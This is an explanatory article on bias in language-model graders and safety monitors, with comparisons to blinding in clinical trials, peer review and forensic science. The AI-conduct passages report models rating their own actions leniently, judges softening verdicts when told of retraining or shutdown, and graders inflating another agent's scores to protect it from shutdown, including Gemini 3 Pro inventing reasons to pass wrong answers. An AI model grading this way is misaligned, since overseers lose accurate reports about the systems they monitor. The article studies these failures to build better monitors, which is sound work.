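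Telling a monitor in a new conversation that it had written the patch made little difference. For a given model, average risk ratings typically stayed within half a point on a 10-point scale, whether the prompt named the monitor, another model or nobody as the author. This may contradict Chae and colleagues less than it seems to, since their 0.43-point shift was also only about 7% of the available range. The insecure patches also contained real flaws for the monitor to find, whereas the story ideas had no right answer.

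The bias was usually much weaker when a model assessed another model's actions, even if the conversation presented them as its own. When Claude Sonnet 4 rated GPT-5's patches in this way, the area under the curve stayed at 0.99. A team that tests its monitor on stored examples from another model could therefore miss the problem. The experiments mostly covered single patches and tool actions, so the size of the effect in long agent runs is unknown.

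Developers can avoid this bias by copying the action into a new conversation before asking for a verdict. That doesn't remove every kind of self-preference, because the judges tested by Ansari and colleagues saw the answers in a prompt without names and still favoured their own. By default, Inspect lets the model under evaluation grade its own work, so there is some risk even when the grading happens in a separate conversation.

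### Judges related to the model under review

A judge may also favour a different model that learned from its outputs. Developers often train a smaller "student" model on text written by a larger one, then use the larger one as the judge. Li, Sun and colleagues call this bias "preference leakage" in their 2025 paper of the same name.

They had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 each answer 30,000 prompts and trained separate students on each set of answers. The large models then judged contests between the students. To score the bias, the researchers took a student's win rate under its own teacher, w, and its win rate under the rival's teacher, v. With m as the average of w and v, the inflation is

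(w − m) / m

The preference leakage score averages this figure over the two students. If each teacher awards its own student 60% of the wins and the other student 40%, m is 50% and the score is 20%. Both teachers judge the same answers, so a difference in the students' ability can't produce this result by itself.

The table shows how the score changed with the judge's relation to the model that generated the training data. The student models in these tests were versions of Mistral 7B, and the judges came from the GPT and Gemini families.

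| Source of the student's training data | Preference leakage score |
|---|---|
| The judge itself | 23.6% |
| A model trained on the judge's outputs | 19.3% to 22.3% |
| A model from the same series as the judge | 8.9% |
| A model from the same family but a different series | 2.8% |

The bias was almost as strong after an extra generation of training. But it was close to zero when GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 judged each other's students, and it was smaller on maths questions than on writing and programming.

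The judges could not reliably identify their own students' answers, and most did no better than guessing. A small classifier trained for the task picked the right student out of three 82% of the time, so the texts contained recognisable traces. When another model rewrote the answers to remove their style, the bias score for GPT and Gemini fell from 17.5% to 9.0%. Style therefore seems to cause much of this bias, even when the judge can't identify the student.

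Leaving the model's name out of the prompt does not prevent preference leakage. Builders need to know where the model's training data came from so that they can choose an unrelated judge, but developers often don't publish this. Comparing verdicts from several judge families can reveal a problem, although those families may share training data too.

### When a model's record is relevant

The case for showing the model's name is strongest when a monitor has to assess risk. If one model has often deleted files without permission and another almost never has, an ambiguous delete command from the first deserves more suspicion.

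Suppose that model A breaks this rule in 1 of every 1,000 runs and model B in 50 of every 1,000. A monitor sees a command that is ten times as likely in a run with misconduct as in an honest one. Bayes' rule gives

odds of misconduct after seeing the command = odds before × 10

For model A, the odds of misconduct rise from 1:999 to about 1:100, a probability of about 1%. For model B, they rise from 50:950 to 500:950, a probability of about 34%. If a person has time to check only some of the runs, it makes sense to check model B's first.

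This argument depends on having a real record of the model's past conduct. A misconduct rate from an older version of the model, or from tests with different tools, may be a poor guide to the current run. A name alone is worse, because the monitor has to fill in the record from whatever it learned in training, including the model's general reputation. The record also doesn't change whether this run broke a rule, and it helps the monitor only when the evidence from the run leaves that question open.

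Builders can use the record without showing it to the monitor. The monitor can rate the run without seeing the model's name, and a program can then apply a lower alarm threshold to model B. This makes the weight given to the record explicit and easy to change. It also avoids counting the record twice.

A model's record should come from checks that didn't depend on its name. Otherwise, if a monitor flags more of model B's runs because of the name, those flags will make the model's record look worse, and that record will seem to justify the extra flags.

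## The consequences of the verdict and the examples in the prompt

Besides the work to be judged, a grader's prompt may include a warning that a low score will lead to the model being retrained, or sample cases with their correct verdicts. Researchers have reported that both change verdicts. The effect of sample cases looks much larger, but the evidence for it comes from a single small judge.

### Warnings about retraining, shutdown and deployment

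*Context Over Content* (Gupta, Nair and colleagues, 2026) tested such warnings on 1,520 fixed responses, all of them single answers rather than agent runs. The prompts came from HarmBench and WildGuard, two benchmarks of requests meant to draw out harmful answers, and from MT-Bench, whose questions are harmless. A quarter of the responses were safe and helpful, a quarter were refusals and a quarter were openly harmful. The rest were borderline, such as one that accurately explained which household chemicals react together but left out the safety advice.

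Three judges labelled every response safe or unsafe under four system prompts, which gave 18,240 judgments.

| Condition | Consequence described in the system prompt |
|---|---|
| Baseline | None |
| Retraining | Models with consistently low scores will undergo mandatory retraining |
| Shutdown | Models with consistently low safety scores will go out of service permanently |
| Deployment | Models with consistently high safety scores will go to millions of users |

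The next table shows how each warning changed the share of responses labelled unsafe, in percentage points. The figures are averages over the three judges: Qwen2.5-72B, DeepSeek-V3 and a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1.

| Type of response | HarmBench: retraining | HarmBench: shutdown | HarmBench: deployment | WildGuard: retraining | WildGuard: shutdown | WildGuard: deployment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
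| Safe | −2.7 | −2.4 | −0.9 | −0.4 | +0.5 | +0.5 |
| Borderline | −6.4 | −4.3 | −7.0 | −1.4 | −2.6 | +0.1 |
| Refusal | −0.7 | −0.7 | −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.1 | +0.4 |
| Openly harmful | −3.2 | −0.5 | −2.9 | −2.2 | −0.7 | +0.5 |

In the paper's main result, DeepSeek-R1 labelled 33.1% of borderline HarmBench answers unsafe with the baseline prompt and 23.3% with the deployment prompt.

DeepSeek-R1 was also the only judge whose reasoning the researchers examined. They searched it for terms such as "retrain", "decommission" and "millions of users", and report no matches in 4,560 judgments made under a warning. They conclude that the warnings make judges lenient in a way that reading their reasoning can't reveal.

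### Does the experiment show leniency?

The effect is mostly confined to HarmBench, where the share of unsafe verdicts fell in 30 of the 36 combinations of judge, warning and response type. On WildGuard, it fell in 16, rose in 13 and stayed the same in 7. Gupta and colleagues report average falls of 2.2 to 3.5 points across the two benchmarks, but averaging their detailed results gives falls of 0.3 to 2.6 points.

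Differences that small could be partly chance. Most combinations contain about 150 responses, so even the headline fall of 9.8 points amounts to about 15 verdicts. DeepSeek-R1 ran with some randomness, and its MT-Bench results cover only 9 to 13 responses per combination. The researchers also compared all three warnings with the same baseline verdicts, so an unusually strict baseline would make every warning appear to increase leniency. *Behind Aggregate Scores* (2026) found that rerunning a judge of paired answers under identical conditions changed 21.2% of the individual outcomes, although the overall score moved by only 0.5 to 1.2 points.

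The baseline prompt was also much shorter than the others. Each warning came with the words "IMPORTANT CONTEXT" and a statement about the purpose of the evaluation. Unlike Brown and colleagues, Gupta and colleagues didn't test neutral text of the same length, so their judges may have reacted to the extra text or to the mention of an evaluation.

A fall in unsafe verdicts can be an improvement, since on safe answers it means fewer false alarms. Verdicts moved most on the borderline answers, which have no independent correct label, so it's unknown how many of those changes were harmful flips. On MT-Bench, the judges became stricter towards refusals. DeepSeek-V3 labelled 55% of them unsafe at baseline and 66% with the shutdown warning.

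On HarmBench, the threat of permanent shutdown had the smallest effect, an average fall of 2.0 points compared with 3.2 for retraining and 2.8 for deployment. It should have had the largest effect if the judges were trying to protect the model. Gupta and colleagues had expected the deployment prompt to make judges stricter, and they suggest that any mention of consequences triggers a habit of avoiding conflict. But a high score benefits the model in all three conditions, so the experiment can't distinguish a general tendency to answer "safe" from leniency meant to help the model. Warning the judges that a model will be shut down if it is wrongly passed could distinguish the two, because leniency would then hurt the model.

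The keyword search is weak evidence that the judges never mentioned the consequences of their verdicts. It would miss a sentence such as "this system could be taken offline". It also found no matches at all, which is odd because the list includes "consequence", "permanently" and "production", words that should appear occasionally in thousands of discussions of crime and dangerous chemicals. The search may not have worked as intended, and the paper describes no test of it on reasoning that did mention a consequence. The results tables also account for only about 3,460 of the 4,560 judgments. Judges often leave authorship labels out of their explanations, so the stated consequences could plausibly influence them without being mentioned, but this search doesn't establish that.

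### Graders that discuss protecting a peer

Other experiments have found graders that write openly about the consequences of a low score. In *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models*, eight models worked as agents in a fictional company, where doing their task faithfully would lead to another agent's shutdown. *Peer Preservation in LLMs*, which repeated part of the study, describes one of the tasks, in which the model scores 20 outputs by another agent against a benchmark. The researchers designed those outputs to fail.

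The models sometimes raised the other agent's score, though nobody had asked them to protect it. Kahn (2026) reports in *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* that Gemini 3 Flash, writing on a scratchpad it believed nobody would read, weighed accurate scoring against protecting its partner. Gemini 3 Pro invented technical reasons for marking wrong answers as correct.

These graders had more information than a one-sentence warning, because they could read about their past work with the other agent. They protected cooperative partners more. The replication found an effect in the same direction in most scenarios across five models, although some rates differed from the original by more than 20 percentage points.

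It also replaced the AI agent with a human employee who would lose their job after a low score. Across four models, the difference between the AI and human versions was not statistically significant. That makes loyalty among AI systems a less likely explanation than a general reluctance to cause harm. The same reluctance could explain why a professor hesitates to fail a student who would lose a scholarship. Kahn lists role-playing and imitation of training data as other possibilities. Whatever the cause, a builder can avoid the problem by leaving the consequence out of everything the grader reads, including any files it can open.

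### Sample cases that mostly pass

Builders often put a few worked examples in the prompt to show the grader how to apply a standard. *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt* (Ahmad, Ahmed and Citi, 2026) tested whether the mix of verdicts in those examples affects the grader's decisions. A model had answered questions about short videos, and a text-only grader, Llama 3.1 8B, accepted or rejected each answer by comparing it with a reference answer. The grader always saw four examples, and it judged the same answers, 200 from each of two datasets, under every mix.

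Two people also labelled every answer, and Claude Opus 4.7 settled their disagreements. According to these labels, 56.5% of the NExT-QA answers and 63.5% of the MSVD-QA answers should have been accepted.

| Sample cases accepted | NExT-QA: accepted | NExT-QA: wrongly accepted | NExT-QA: wrongly rejected | MSVD-QA: accepted | MSVD-QA: wrongly accepted | MSVD-QA: wrongly rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
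| 1 of 4 | 58.0% | 33 | 30 | 64.0% | 31 | 30 |
| 2 of 4, first set | 55.5% | 40 | 42 | 61.5% | 35 | 39 |
| 2 of 4, second set | 55.0% | 33 | 36 | 66.0% | 32 | 27 |
| 3 of 4 | 86.0% | 66 | 7 | 83.0% | 52 | 13 |

When most of the sample verdicts in the prompt were acceptances, the judge's acceptance rate was 29.5 points above the human standard on NExT-QA and 19.5 points above it on MSVD-QA. When most were rejections, the rate stayed within 1.5 points of the standard. An earlier score can also influence a judge's verdict, but it concerns the work under review, whereas these sample verdicts concerned other answers.

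The judge's total number of mistakes hardly changed. On NExT-QA, it made 73 mistakes with mostly accepted samples and between 63 and 82 with the other sets. The samples turned wrong rejections into wrong acceptances, so a builder who checked only the judge's accuracy could miss the problem while every system's benchmark score rose by 20 or 30 points.

The claim that the bias works in only one direction is less certain. Ahmad and colleagues tested one set of samples for each imbalance, and the mostly accepted set also contained a different mix of question types. They suggest that the judge already tended towards acceptance, so accepted samples strengthened that tendency and rejected ones had to overcome it. But with balanced samples its acceptance rate was within 2.5 points of the human standard, which shows no such tendency, and they didn't record the probabilities that could be used to test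 the idea.

Tests with a single sample case provide some evidence that the sample's verdict affects the acceptance rate. Accepted samples led to rates about 5 points higher than rejected ones on NExT-QA and 7 points higher on MSVD-QA. However, the rate on NExT-QA ranged from 53% to 71% depending on the sample, and in these tests the sample could also have changed the answers being judged. Ahmad and colleagues recommend balancing accepted and rejected samples and averaging results over at least four sets of samples.

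A builder usually chooses samples to illustrate the standard, including its difficult cases, rather than to show how often work passes. So balanced samples need not be misleading even if 95% of real login fixes are sound. Four samples would be too few to estimate that rate well anyway.

### The cost of each mistake

Someone does have to consider the stakes when one kind of mistake is worse than the other. Let p be the probability that a run contains a violation, F the cost of a false alarm and M the cost of a missed violation. Flagging the run has an expected cost of (1 − p) × F, and letting it pass has an expected cost of p × M. Flagging is the cheaper choice when p is at least

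p* = F / (F + M)

Suppose a false alarm wastes 10 minutes of a reviewer's time. (The figures are invented.)

| Where the agent works | Cost of a missed violation | Flag when the probability is at least |
|---|---|---|
| Test server | 30 minutes of repairs | 25% |
| Live customer database | 190 minutes of repairs | 5% |

A run with a 12% chance of a violation should pass on the test server and be flagged on the live database. The evidence is the same in both cases, so the grader should report the same probability. Likewise, if a wrong fail would trigger expensive retraining, F should include that expense, but the expense doesn't affect whether the agent broke a rule.

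A builder could state the costs of errors in the prompt and let the grader adjust its verdicts to them. In *Misaligned Clinical Risk Classification and Cost Asymmetry in Open-Weight Large Language Models*, Liu, Ding and colleagues (2026) tested this with four older models that classified 768 patients as at high or low risk of diabetes. Raising the stated cost of a missed case should produce more "high" verdicts, and raising the cost of a false alarm should produce more "low" ones. Both shifts occurred in only 2 of 12 combinations of model and wording. The two larger models showed both shifts with the original wording, but not with either of two paraphrases.

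Even a statement that the two mistakes were equally serious moved all four models towards "low". Mentioning how serious the mistakes are can therefore shift a verdict towards the reassuring answer, which might also explain part of what Gupta and colleagues saw. But a grader that is told nothing about this still isn't neutral, because each model had a default threshold that nobody had chosen. Without such a statement, the four models wrongly gave a "high" verdict to between 51% and 72% of the patients who did not have diabetes.

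In *Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers*, Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues (2026) asked six small models for a probability, then presented the same evidence with costs attached. When the models answered without reasoning first, the costs shifted their stated probabilities by roughly 0.16 to 0.24, after allowing for random variation. Between a quarter and a half of their decisions also contradicted the probability they had just given. For three of the models, reasoning first cut these contradictions to between 5% and 8%, and earlier studies found frontier models fairly coherent, so a strong grader may handle stated costs better.

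A dramatic warning in a prompt is worse than a full statement of costs. "A missed violation would be disastrous" gives M, at best, and leaves out F. When Yamin and colleagues withheld one or both costs, the models that answered directly identified which costs, if any, were missing in only 11% to 43% of cases.

### Setting the threshold outside the grader

Alternatively, the grader can estimate the probability of a violation, and a program can compare that estimate with the threshold p*. *Calibration and Risk-Budgeted Decisions with System One Models* (2026) does this with a fixed scoring model and a separate threshold. The grader's prompt leaves out the consequences of each kind of error, so they can't affect how it reads the evidence. If those consequences change, the builder can apply a new threshold to the stored scores without regrading anything.

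The formula works only if the scores are calibrated, meaning that about 12% of the runs rated 12% contain violations. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) tested the effect of poor calibration. It assigned a wrong automatic action ten times the loss of a human review, so acting automatically made sense only above 90% confidence. With that threshold, a well-calibrated model's average loss was equivalent to 0.25 reviews per item. A poorly calibrated model's was 0.99, about the same as having a person review everything. Rescaling the second model's scores reduced its loss to 0.79.

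A builder can also choose the threshold from runs that people have labelled. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026) does this to keep the judge's error rate below a chosen limit. When the judge is too uncertain, it searches the web for more evidence, and if that doesn't help, it passes the case to a person. Choosing a threshold this way is harder for rare, serious violations, because the labelled set may contain only a few. In *Confidence Is Not a Promise*, when a wrong action was counted as equal to 100 reviews, a threshold fitted to a handful of errors gave one model a loss equal to 0.90 reviews per item, compared with 0.59 for the threshold from the formula.

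Some facts about the stakes still belong in the prompt because they affect what counts as a violation. A grader may need to know that a database holds real customer records if the rules forbid changing those without permission. A grader with tools may also need to know which runs deserve a longer investigation, although the builder can instead give it more turns on those runs. In either case, the grader doesn't need to know what will happen to the model after a failing verdict.

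## Blinding in clinical trials, peer review and forensic science

Clinical researchers, journal editors and forensic laboratories were hiding facts from human judges decades before anyone used a language model as a grader.

| Field | Who judges | What stays hidden | Usual method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinical trials | The person who assesses a patient's outcome | Which treatment the patient received | A placebo, or an outside assessor who sees only photographs or scans |
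| Peer review | The reviewer of a paper | The authors' names and institutions | Authors remove them from the manuscript |
| Forensic science | The examiner who compares a trace with a suspect's sample | Confessions, other evidence, earlier conclusions | A case manager filters the file, and the suspect's sample comes last |

### Two assessors, one patient

A trial can blind the patients, the staff who treat them and the assessors who record the outcomes. Patients and staff who know the treatment may behave differently, which can change the patient's health. An assessor who knows the treatment may record the same state of health differently, an error called observer bias or detection bias. The assessor is the closest counterpart to a grader that reads a finished run.

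Assessors can often be blinded when nobody else can. A surgeon knows which operation she performed, for example, but someone who doesn't know can rate a photograph of the scar. Even so, many trials don't use blinded assessors. Hróbjartsson, Thomsen and colleagues (2012), in *Observer bias in randomised clinical trials with binary outcomes*, cite a study in which 90% of trials in orthopaedic trauma had no blinded assessment. Kahan, Rehal and Cro (2015), in *Blinded Outcome Assessment Was Infrequently Used and Poorly Reported in Open Trials*, found that 152 of 258 trials in four leading medical journals were at least partly open, meaning that some of the patients or staff knew which treatment each patient was getting.

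The best way to measure observer bias is to have a blinded and an unblinded assessor judge the same patients. Hróbjartsson and colleagues found 21 trials with usable data of this kind, covering 4,391 patients. Most of the outcomes required judgment, such as whether a wound had healed or how severe a patient's angina was.

For each trial, they calculated the treatment's odds ratio twice, once from each assessor's records. The odds ratio is the odds of a bad outcome with the new treatment divided by the odds without it, so a figure below 1 favours the treatment. They then divided one result by the other:

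ratio of odds ratios = odds ratio from unblinded assessors / odds ratio from blinded assessors

The average was 0.64, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.43 to 0.96. Suppose half the patients in the control group do badly and blinded assessors find an odds ratio of 0.80. Then 44% of the treated patients do badly. Unblinded assessors with the average bias would report that only 34% did, so the treatment would seem to prevent 16 bad outcomes per 100 patients instead of 6.

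The unblinded assessors were lenient towards everyone, but more so towards patients who had received the new treatment. They recorded 35% fewer failures than the blinded assessors in the treated groups and 18% fewer in the control groups.

Very few patients account for the bias. In the 12 trials with data on agreement, the blinded and unblinded assessors gave the same verdict on a median of 78% of patients. Most of their disagreements cancelled out, and reclassifying a median of 3% of a trial's patients would have removed the difference between their estimates of the treatment's effect. In one trial of 140 patients with multiple sclerosis, reclassifying two was enough. High agreement between blinded and unblinded assessors therefore does not guarantee a fair comparison.

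### The null result from 142 meta-analyses

In the MetaBLIND study, *Impact of blinding on estimated treatment effects in randomised clinical trials* (2020), Moustgaard, Clayton and colleagues looked for the same bias in another way. They took 142 meta-analyses, each pooling several trials of similar treatments, and compared the blinded trials with the unblinded ones within each meta-analysis.

| Who was or wasn't blind | Type of outcome | Trials | Ratio of odds ratios | 95% credible interval |
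|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patients | Reported by patients | 132 | 0.91 | 0.61 to 1.34 |
| Patients | Reported by blinded observers | 95 | 0.98 | 0.69 to 1.39 |
| Care providers | Their own decisions, such as readmission | 173 | 1.01 | 0.84 to 1.19 |
| Care providers | Assessed by blinded observers or patients | 91 | 0.97 | 0.64 to 1.45 |
| Outcome assessors | Subjective | 397 | 1.01 | 0.86 to 1.18 |

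None of the five comparisons showed an average effect. For outcome assessors, the ratio was 0.94 for the least subjective outcomes, 1.05 for the middle group and 1.10 for the most subjective, so it didn't move towards greater bias as outcomes became more subjective. Moustgaard and colleagues write that they hadn't expected this.

The two findings conflict less than they seem to, because their confidence intervals overlap. The interval from the paired assessors extends up to 0.96 and MetaBLIND's interval for assessors extends down to 0.86, so an average bias that inflates odds ratios by 4% to 14% would fit both.

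When two assessors judge the same patients, differences between patients can't explain why their judgements differ. MetaBLIND compared different trials, and trials without blinding may differ from blinded ones in other ways. Moustgaard and colleagues give the example of trials run under everyday conditions, with a broad mix of patients and little control over whether they take their medicine. Such trials may blind less often and also find smaller benefits, which would hide any exaggeration caused by the lack of blinding. Blinding that fails partway through a trial and mistakes about which trials were blind would also shrink the apparent difference.

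The samples also differed. Of the 21 trials with paired assessors, 15 tested surgery or another procedure, while about two-thirds of all the trials in MetaBLIND tested drugs. Researchers may use two kinds of assessor because they suspect bias. An average near 1 doesn't mean that each trial is free of bias. In one trial that Hróbjartsson and colleagues included, which compared a pill with the same drug given by drip, the unblinded assessors seemed to favour the control group. They advise against using their 36% as a standard correction, because assessors' hopes vary from trial to trial.

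Later work hasn't settled the matter. A meta-analysis, *The impact of blinding on trial results*, concludes that unblinded assessors probably exaggerate benefits, with moderate certainty for comparisons within trials and low certainty for comparisons between them. *Influence of lack of blinding on the estimation of medication-related harms* compared drug side effects across 858 trials and found a ratio of 1.00 for assessors (interval 0.94 to 1.07). Moustgaard and colleagues still recommend blinding where it is feasible. The evidence from paired assessors deserves more weight on whether knowing the treatment can sway a judge, but MetaBLIND is a reason not to assume that the effect is usually large.

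### Testing whether blinding held

Blinding can fail without anyone breaking the rules. Hróbjartsson and colleagues excluded trials in which, for example, the X-rays showed the ceramic material used in the new treatment. Editing the images can sometimes prevent this. They cite a study in which researchers digitally altered X-rays of hip fractures to hide the type of implant, and surgeons rated the quality of the repair just as reliably.

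The usual test is to ask assessors or patients which treatment they think each patient received, with "don't know" as an option. A common index, calculated separately for each treatment group, is

blinding index = (right guesses − wrong guesses) / all answers

Random guessing would give an index of 0, and guessing correctly every time would give 1. If an assessor guesses "drug" for 50 of the 100 patients who received it, "placebo" for 30 and "don't know" for 20, the index is 0.2. Each group needs its own index because an assessor who always answers "drug" scores 1 in the drug group and −1 in the placebo group, even though he can't tell the groups apart.

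A high index doesn't prove that the blinding failed. If the drug works, an assessor who sees a patient recover can reasonably guess that the patient received it. The guess then follows from the outcome instead of influencing it. Asking assessors to guess before the outcome is visible avoids this problem but misses any clue that appears later.

### Authors' names in peer review

Journals began to hide authors' names in the 1950s. According to *The changing forms and expectations of peer review*, the *American Sociological Review* was the first to require a detachable cover page, so that editors could remove the author's name and institution before sending a paper to reviewers. Single-blind review hides the reviewers' identities from the authors, and double-blind review also hides the authors' identities from the reviewers.

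Tomkins, Zhang and Heavlin (2017), in *Single versus Double Blind Reviewing at WSDM 2017*, compared single-blind and double-blind review at a computer science conference. They randomly divided the reviewers into two groups and assigned each of 500 papers to two reviewers from each group. The reviewing software showed the authors' names and institutions to only one group. The papers themselves were anonymous for everyone.

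The researchers then compared papers that the blinded reviewers had rated equally good, and estimated how much an author's status changed the odds that a reviewer who could see that status would favour the paper.

| Paper has an author who is | Odds of a favourable review multiplied by | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| At a top company | 2.10 | 0.002 |
| Famous in the field | 1.63 | 0.027 |
| At a top university | 1.58 | 0.012 |
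| A woman | 0.78 | 0.16 |

For a paper with a 25% chance of a favourable review, a famous author would raise that to about 35% and a top company to about 41%. The result for women could be due to chance in this experiment, but Tomkins and colleagues found a significant disadvantage when they combined it with earlier studies. Average scores were about the same in both groups, so comparing only the averages would not have shown these effects.

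Seeing authors' names also affected which papers reviewers wanted to review. Reviewers who saw the names asked for an average of 19.9 papers, compared with 24.9 in the blinded group, and favoured papers from top institutions. The two groups of reviewers for a given paper may therefore have differed in ways other than whether they saw the names.

*On Testing for Biases in Peer Review* (2019) raises a more technical objection. Tomkins and colleagues used blinded reviewers' scores to measure a paper's quality, but the scores of two blinded reviewers of the same paper had a correlation of only 0.38. If famous authors write better papers on average, fame will predict some of the quality that those noisy scores miss, and unbiased reviewers could appear to favour famous authors. Under plausible conditions, the test would produce false positives more often than its p-values imply. Anyone who measures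 a grader's bias by correcting for quality with another grader's imperfect scores faces the same problem.

An experiment with a single paper avoids the problem, because the quality can't vary. *Nobel and novice* (Huber, Inoua and colleagues, 2022) used a real manuscript by the Nobel laureate Vernon Smith and his little-known former student Sabiou Inoua. The researchers invited 3,300 people to review it and showed each of them Smith's name, Inoua's name, or neither.

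| Name shown | Agreed to review | Recommended rejection |
|---|---|---|
| Smith | 38.5% | 23% |
| None | 30.7% | 48% |
| Inoua | 28.5% | 65% |

People who accept an invitation because of a famous name may be kinder reviewers to begin with. *Pandora's Box* reports that the researchers controlled for this by taking only the people who had agreed without seeing a name and randomly giving them one of the three versions to review.

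Compared with showing no name, the middle row of the table, showing Smith's name lowered the rejection rate by 25 percentage points and showing Inoua's raised it by 17. Removing the names would take away an advantage from one author and a handicap from the other. Both names were accurate, since both men had written the paper. The size of the effect may not apply elsewhere, because few authors are Nobel laureates and this was only one manuscript.

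### Less agreement without names

Hiding authors' names can make reviewers agree less. Information Matters' *does double blind peer review reduce bias* (2022) describes a study in which double-blind review reduced prestige bias by less than its authors had hoped and increased the variation between reviewers' ratings of the same paper. Lower agreement isn't necessarily a loss, because when reviewers all defer to a famous name, their agreement adds little evidence about the paper, just as copied votes add little to a panel of graders.

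Much of the disagreement between blinded and unblinded reviews comes from noise in the ratings. *Blinded versus Unblinded Review* put 530 conference submissions through both blinded and unblinded (single-blind) review. Only 40% of the top-rated submissions were the same under both, partly because each system's ratings were noisy. Single-blind review also favoured more senior co-authors. A builder who compares one blinded verdict with one informed verdict on the same run likewise can't tell how much of any difference comes from the blinding and how much from noise.

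Showing reviewers the authors' names can help with verification. *The Peer Review Process* notes that a reviewer who knows who the authors are can check a paper's claims against their earlier work. But an editor could supply the earlier results without naming the authors, at least when the papers are not too recognisable.

### How often reviewers guess the authors

Le Goues, Brun and colleagues (2017), in *Effectiveness of Anonymization in Double-Blind Review*, asked reviewers at three computer science conferences whether they thought they knew an author of each paper and, if so, to name one.

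| Conference | Reviews with a correct guess | Share of guesses that were right | Papers with at least one correct guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASE | 9.8% | 72.1% | 24.6% |
| OOPSLA | 25.6% | 85.3% | 50.0% |
| PLDI | 19.1% | 74.1% | 44.1% |

Most individual reviews were effectively blind. But each paper had at least three reviewers, so at two of the conferences, close to half of the papers had a reviewer who recognised an author. Self-described experts guessed more often than others but were generally no more accurate. The form at ASE asked reviewers to explain their guesses, and the most common reason was the paper's topic, with 75 responses. Another 31 mentioned obvious references to the authors' earlier work, data or code, and 21 reviewers had already read a draft or reviewed the paper elsewhere. Even full compliance with anonymisation rules can't prevent guesses based on a paper's topic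 or on a draft the reviewer has already read.

The guesses also show why the results of a blinding test need careful interpretation. PLDI accepted 6.8% of the papers for which no reviewer guessed an author, 22.3% of those with a correct guess and 25.0% of those where every guess was wrong. The wrong guesses can't have improved a paper's chances by revealing a real author's reputation. Le Goues and colleagues suggest that reviewers were more willing to attribute a paper to a known researcher when they already thought it was good.

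Software may be better than people at identifying authors. Gloire and Mitra (2026), in *Large Language Models Threaten Double-blind Review*, gave the language model Qwen2.5-72B the titles and abstracts of papers published after its training data ended, and five possible authors for each. The model ranked the true author first 42% of the time. Twenty researchers who each tried five papers were right 11% of the time.

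The fourfold gap overstates the model's skill because the people did worse than chance, which makes them an odd baseline. Picking one of five names at random would be right 20% of the time, and the model was right about twice as often. When the researchers drew the other four names from unrelated fields, the model's shortlist averaged 1.8 names and included the true author 84% of the time. When they used the most closely matched specialists, the shortlist averaged 2.8 names and included the true author 51% of the time, which is no better than a random shortlist of that size. The model seems to have worked largely from the topic, which let it narrow down the field, but the experiment gives little reason to think it could tell close colleagues apart.

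### Do reviewers stick to their first score?

Many conferences let authors reply to a review, after which the reviewer may change the score. If reviewers stay too close to their first score, as people do with arbitrary numbers in laboratory studies of anchoring, recording a verdict before revealing more information would have a serious drawback.

Liu, Jecmen and colleagues (2023), in *Testing for Reviewer Anchoring in Peer Review*, tested this with 108 researchers who had a doctorate or were studying for one. Each reviewed the same invented paper on a web page. Half saw the main result as an animated chart that ended with an improvement of more than 33% in the outcome measured. The other half saw the chart frozen on its first frame, which showed an improvement of less than 2%. After this second group had submitted their scores, the experimenter claimed that a technical fault had stopped the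 animation, asked them to reload the page and invited them to revise their reviews.

Blaming a fault in the web page was a clever design choice. In a real review, a reviewer who keeps a low score after a good reply may be punishing the authors for their original mistake or may find the reply unconvincing. In this experiment, the authors had made no mistake, and everyone received the same correction.

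| Score | Frozen chart, first score | Frozen chart, revised score | Working chart from the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluation (1 to 4) | 1.91 | 2.39 | 2.35 |
| Overall (1 to 10) | 5.52 | 5.91 | 6.04 |

The revised scores did not differ significantly from those of reviewers who had seen the working chart from the start. The evaluation score, which rated the evidence for the paper's conclusions, was clearly lower before revision, and the gap then closed completely. For that score, this is fairly good evidence against strong anchoring.

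The overall score provides weaker evidence. The first scores were only about half a point below the others, and the margin of error around the revised comparison is wide enough to include a gap that large. Reviewers who were unsure of their judgment did seem to keep their first overall score, but there were only 13 of them in each group. The trial also concerned reviewers' own scores, and other people's may be harder to resist. Liu and colleagues cite an experiment in which 47% of reviewers changed their scores after seeing scores attributed to fictitious reviewers.

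At the conference that Tomkins and colleagues studied, blind reviewers learned the authors' names after submitting their scores. They changed 41 scores during the discussion, and reviewers who had already known the names changed 32, a difference that could be due to chance. These counts are not evidence that judging first without the names prevents later correction, or that revealing the names later simply undoes the blinding.

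### Fingerprints and the Mayfield error

In 2004, the FBI wrongly matched a fingerprint from the Madrid train bombings to Brandon Mayfield, a lawyer in Oregon. An official inquiry found that circular reasoning had played a part, according to *Biased and Biasing*. An examiner who has studied a suspect's clear print may start to see its details in a blurred print from the crime scene, and count those details as evidence of a match.

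The cognitive scientist Itiel Dror and two colleagues used this case in a 2006 experiment. They gave each of five experienced fingerprint examiners a pair of prints from the examiner's own casework, which that examiner had declared a match about five years earlier. The examiners didn't know this, and the researchers told them that the pair was the one the FBI had got wrong. Three said that the prints didn't match, one couldn't decide, and one repeated the original conclusion.

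Five examiners are too few for a reliable estimate, and the suggestion was unusually strong. In a second study with six examiners, Dror and a colleague used more ordinary hints, such as that the suspect had confessed or had been in custody at the time of the crime. Four of the six changed at least one earlier decision, but some of the changes happened without any hint. Examiners, like graders, are partly inconsistent from one occasion to the next, so context doesn't explain every reversal.

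Similar findings exist outside fingerprint analysis. *The effects of contextual bias on face recognition decisions* cites a review that found 29 studies, across 14 forensic disciplines, in which expectations influenced judgments. The paper also names the ambiguity of the evidence as a key factor in whether bias affects a decision.

Machine output can also bias judgments. In *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches*, participants compared a criminal's face with three candidates that a search had supposedly returned. The researchers assigned similarity scores to the candidates at random, and participants thought those with higher scores looked more like the criminal. A randomly assigned note that a candidate had committed similar crimes had the same effect. All the candidates were innocent, yet 74% of participants identified one of them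 in the test with scores and 57% in the test with criminal histories.

### Task-relevant information and the case manager

Forensic scientists divide information by whether the task requires it. The US National Commission on Forensic Science adopted a definition in 2015 under which a fact is task-relevant if an examiner needs it to draw a conclusion from the physical evidence by correctly applying an accepted method. The surface a print was left on is relevant to a fingerprint examiner because a curved bottle distorts the ridges. A confession is irrelevant, however strongly it suggests guilt, because it doesn't change what the ridges look like.

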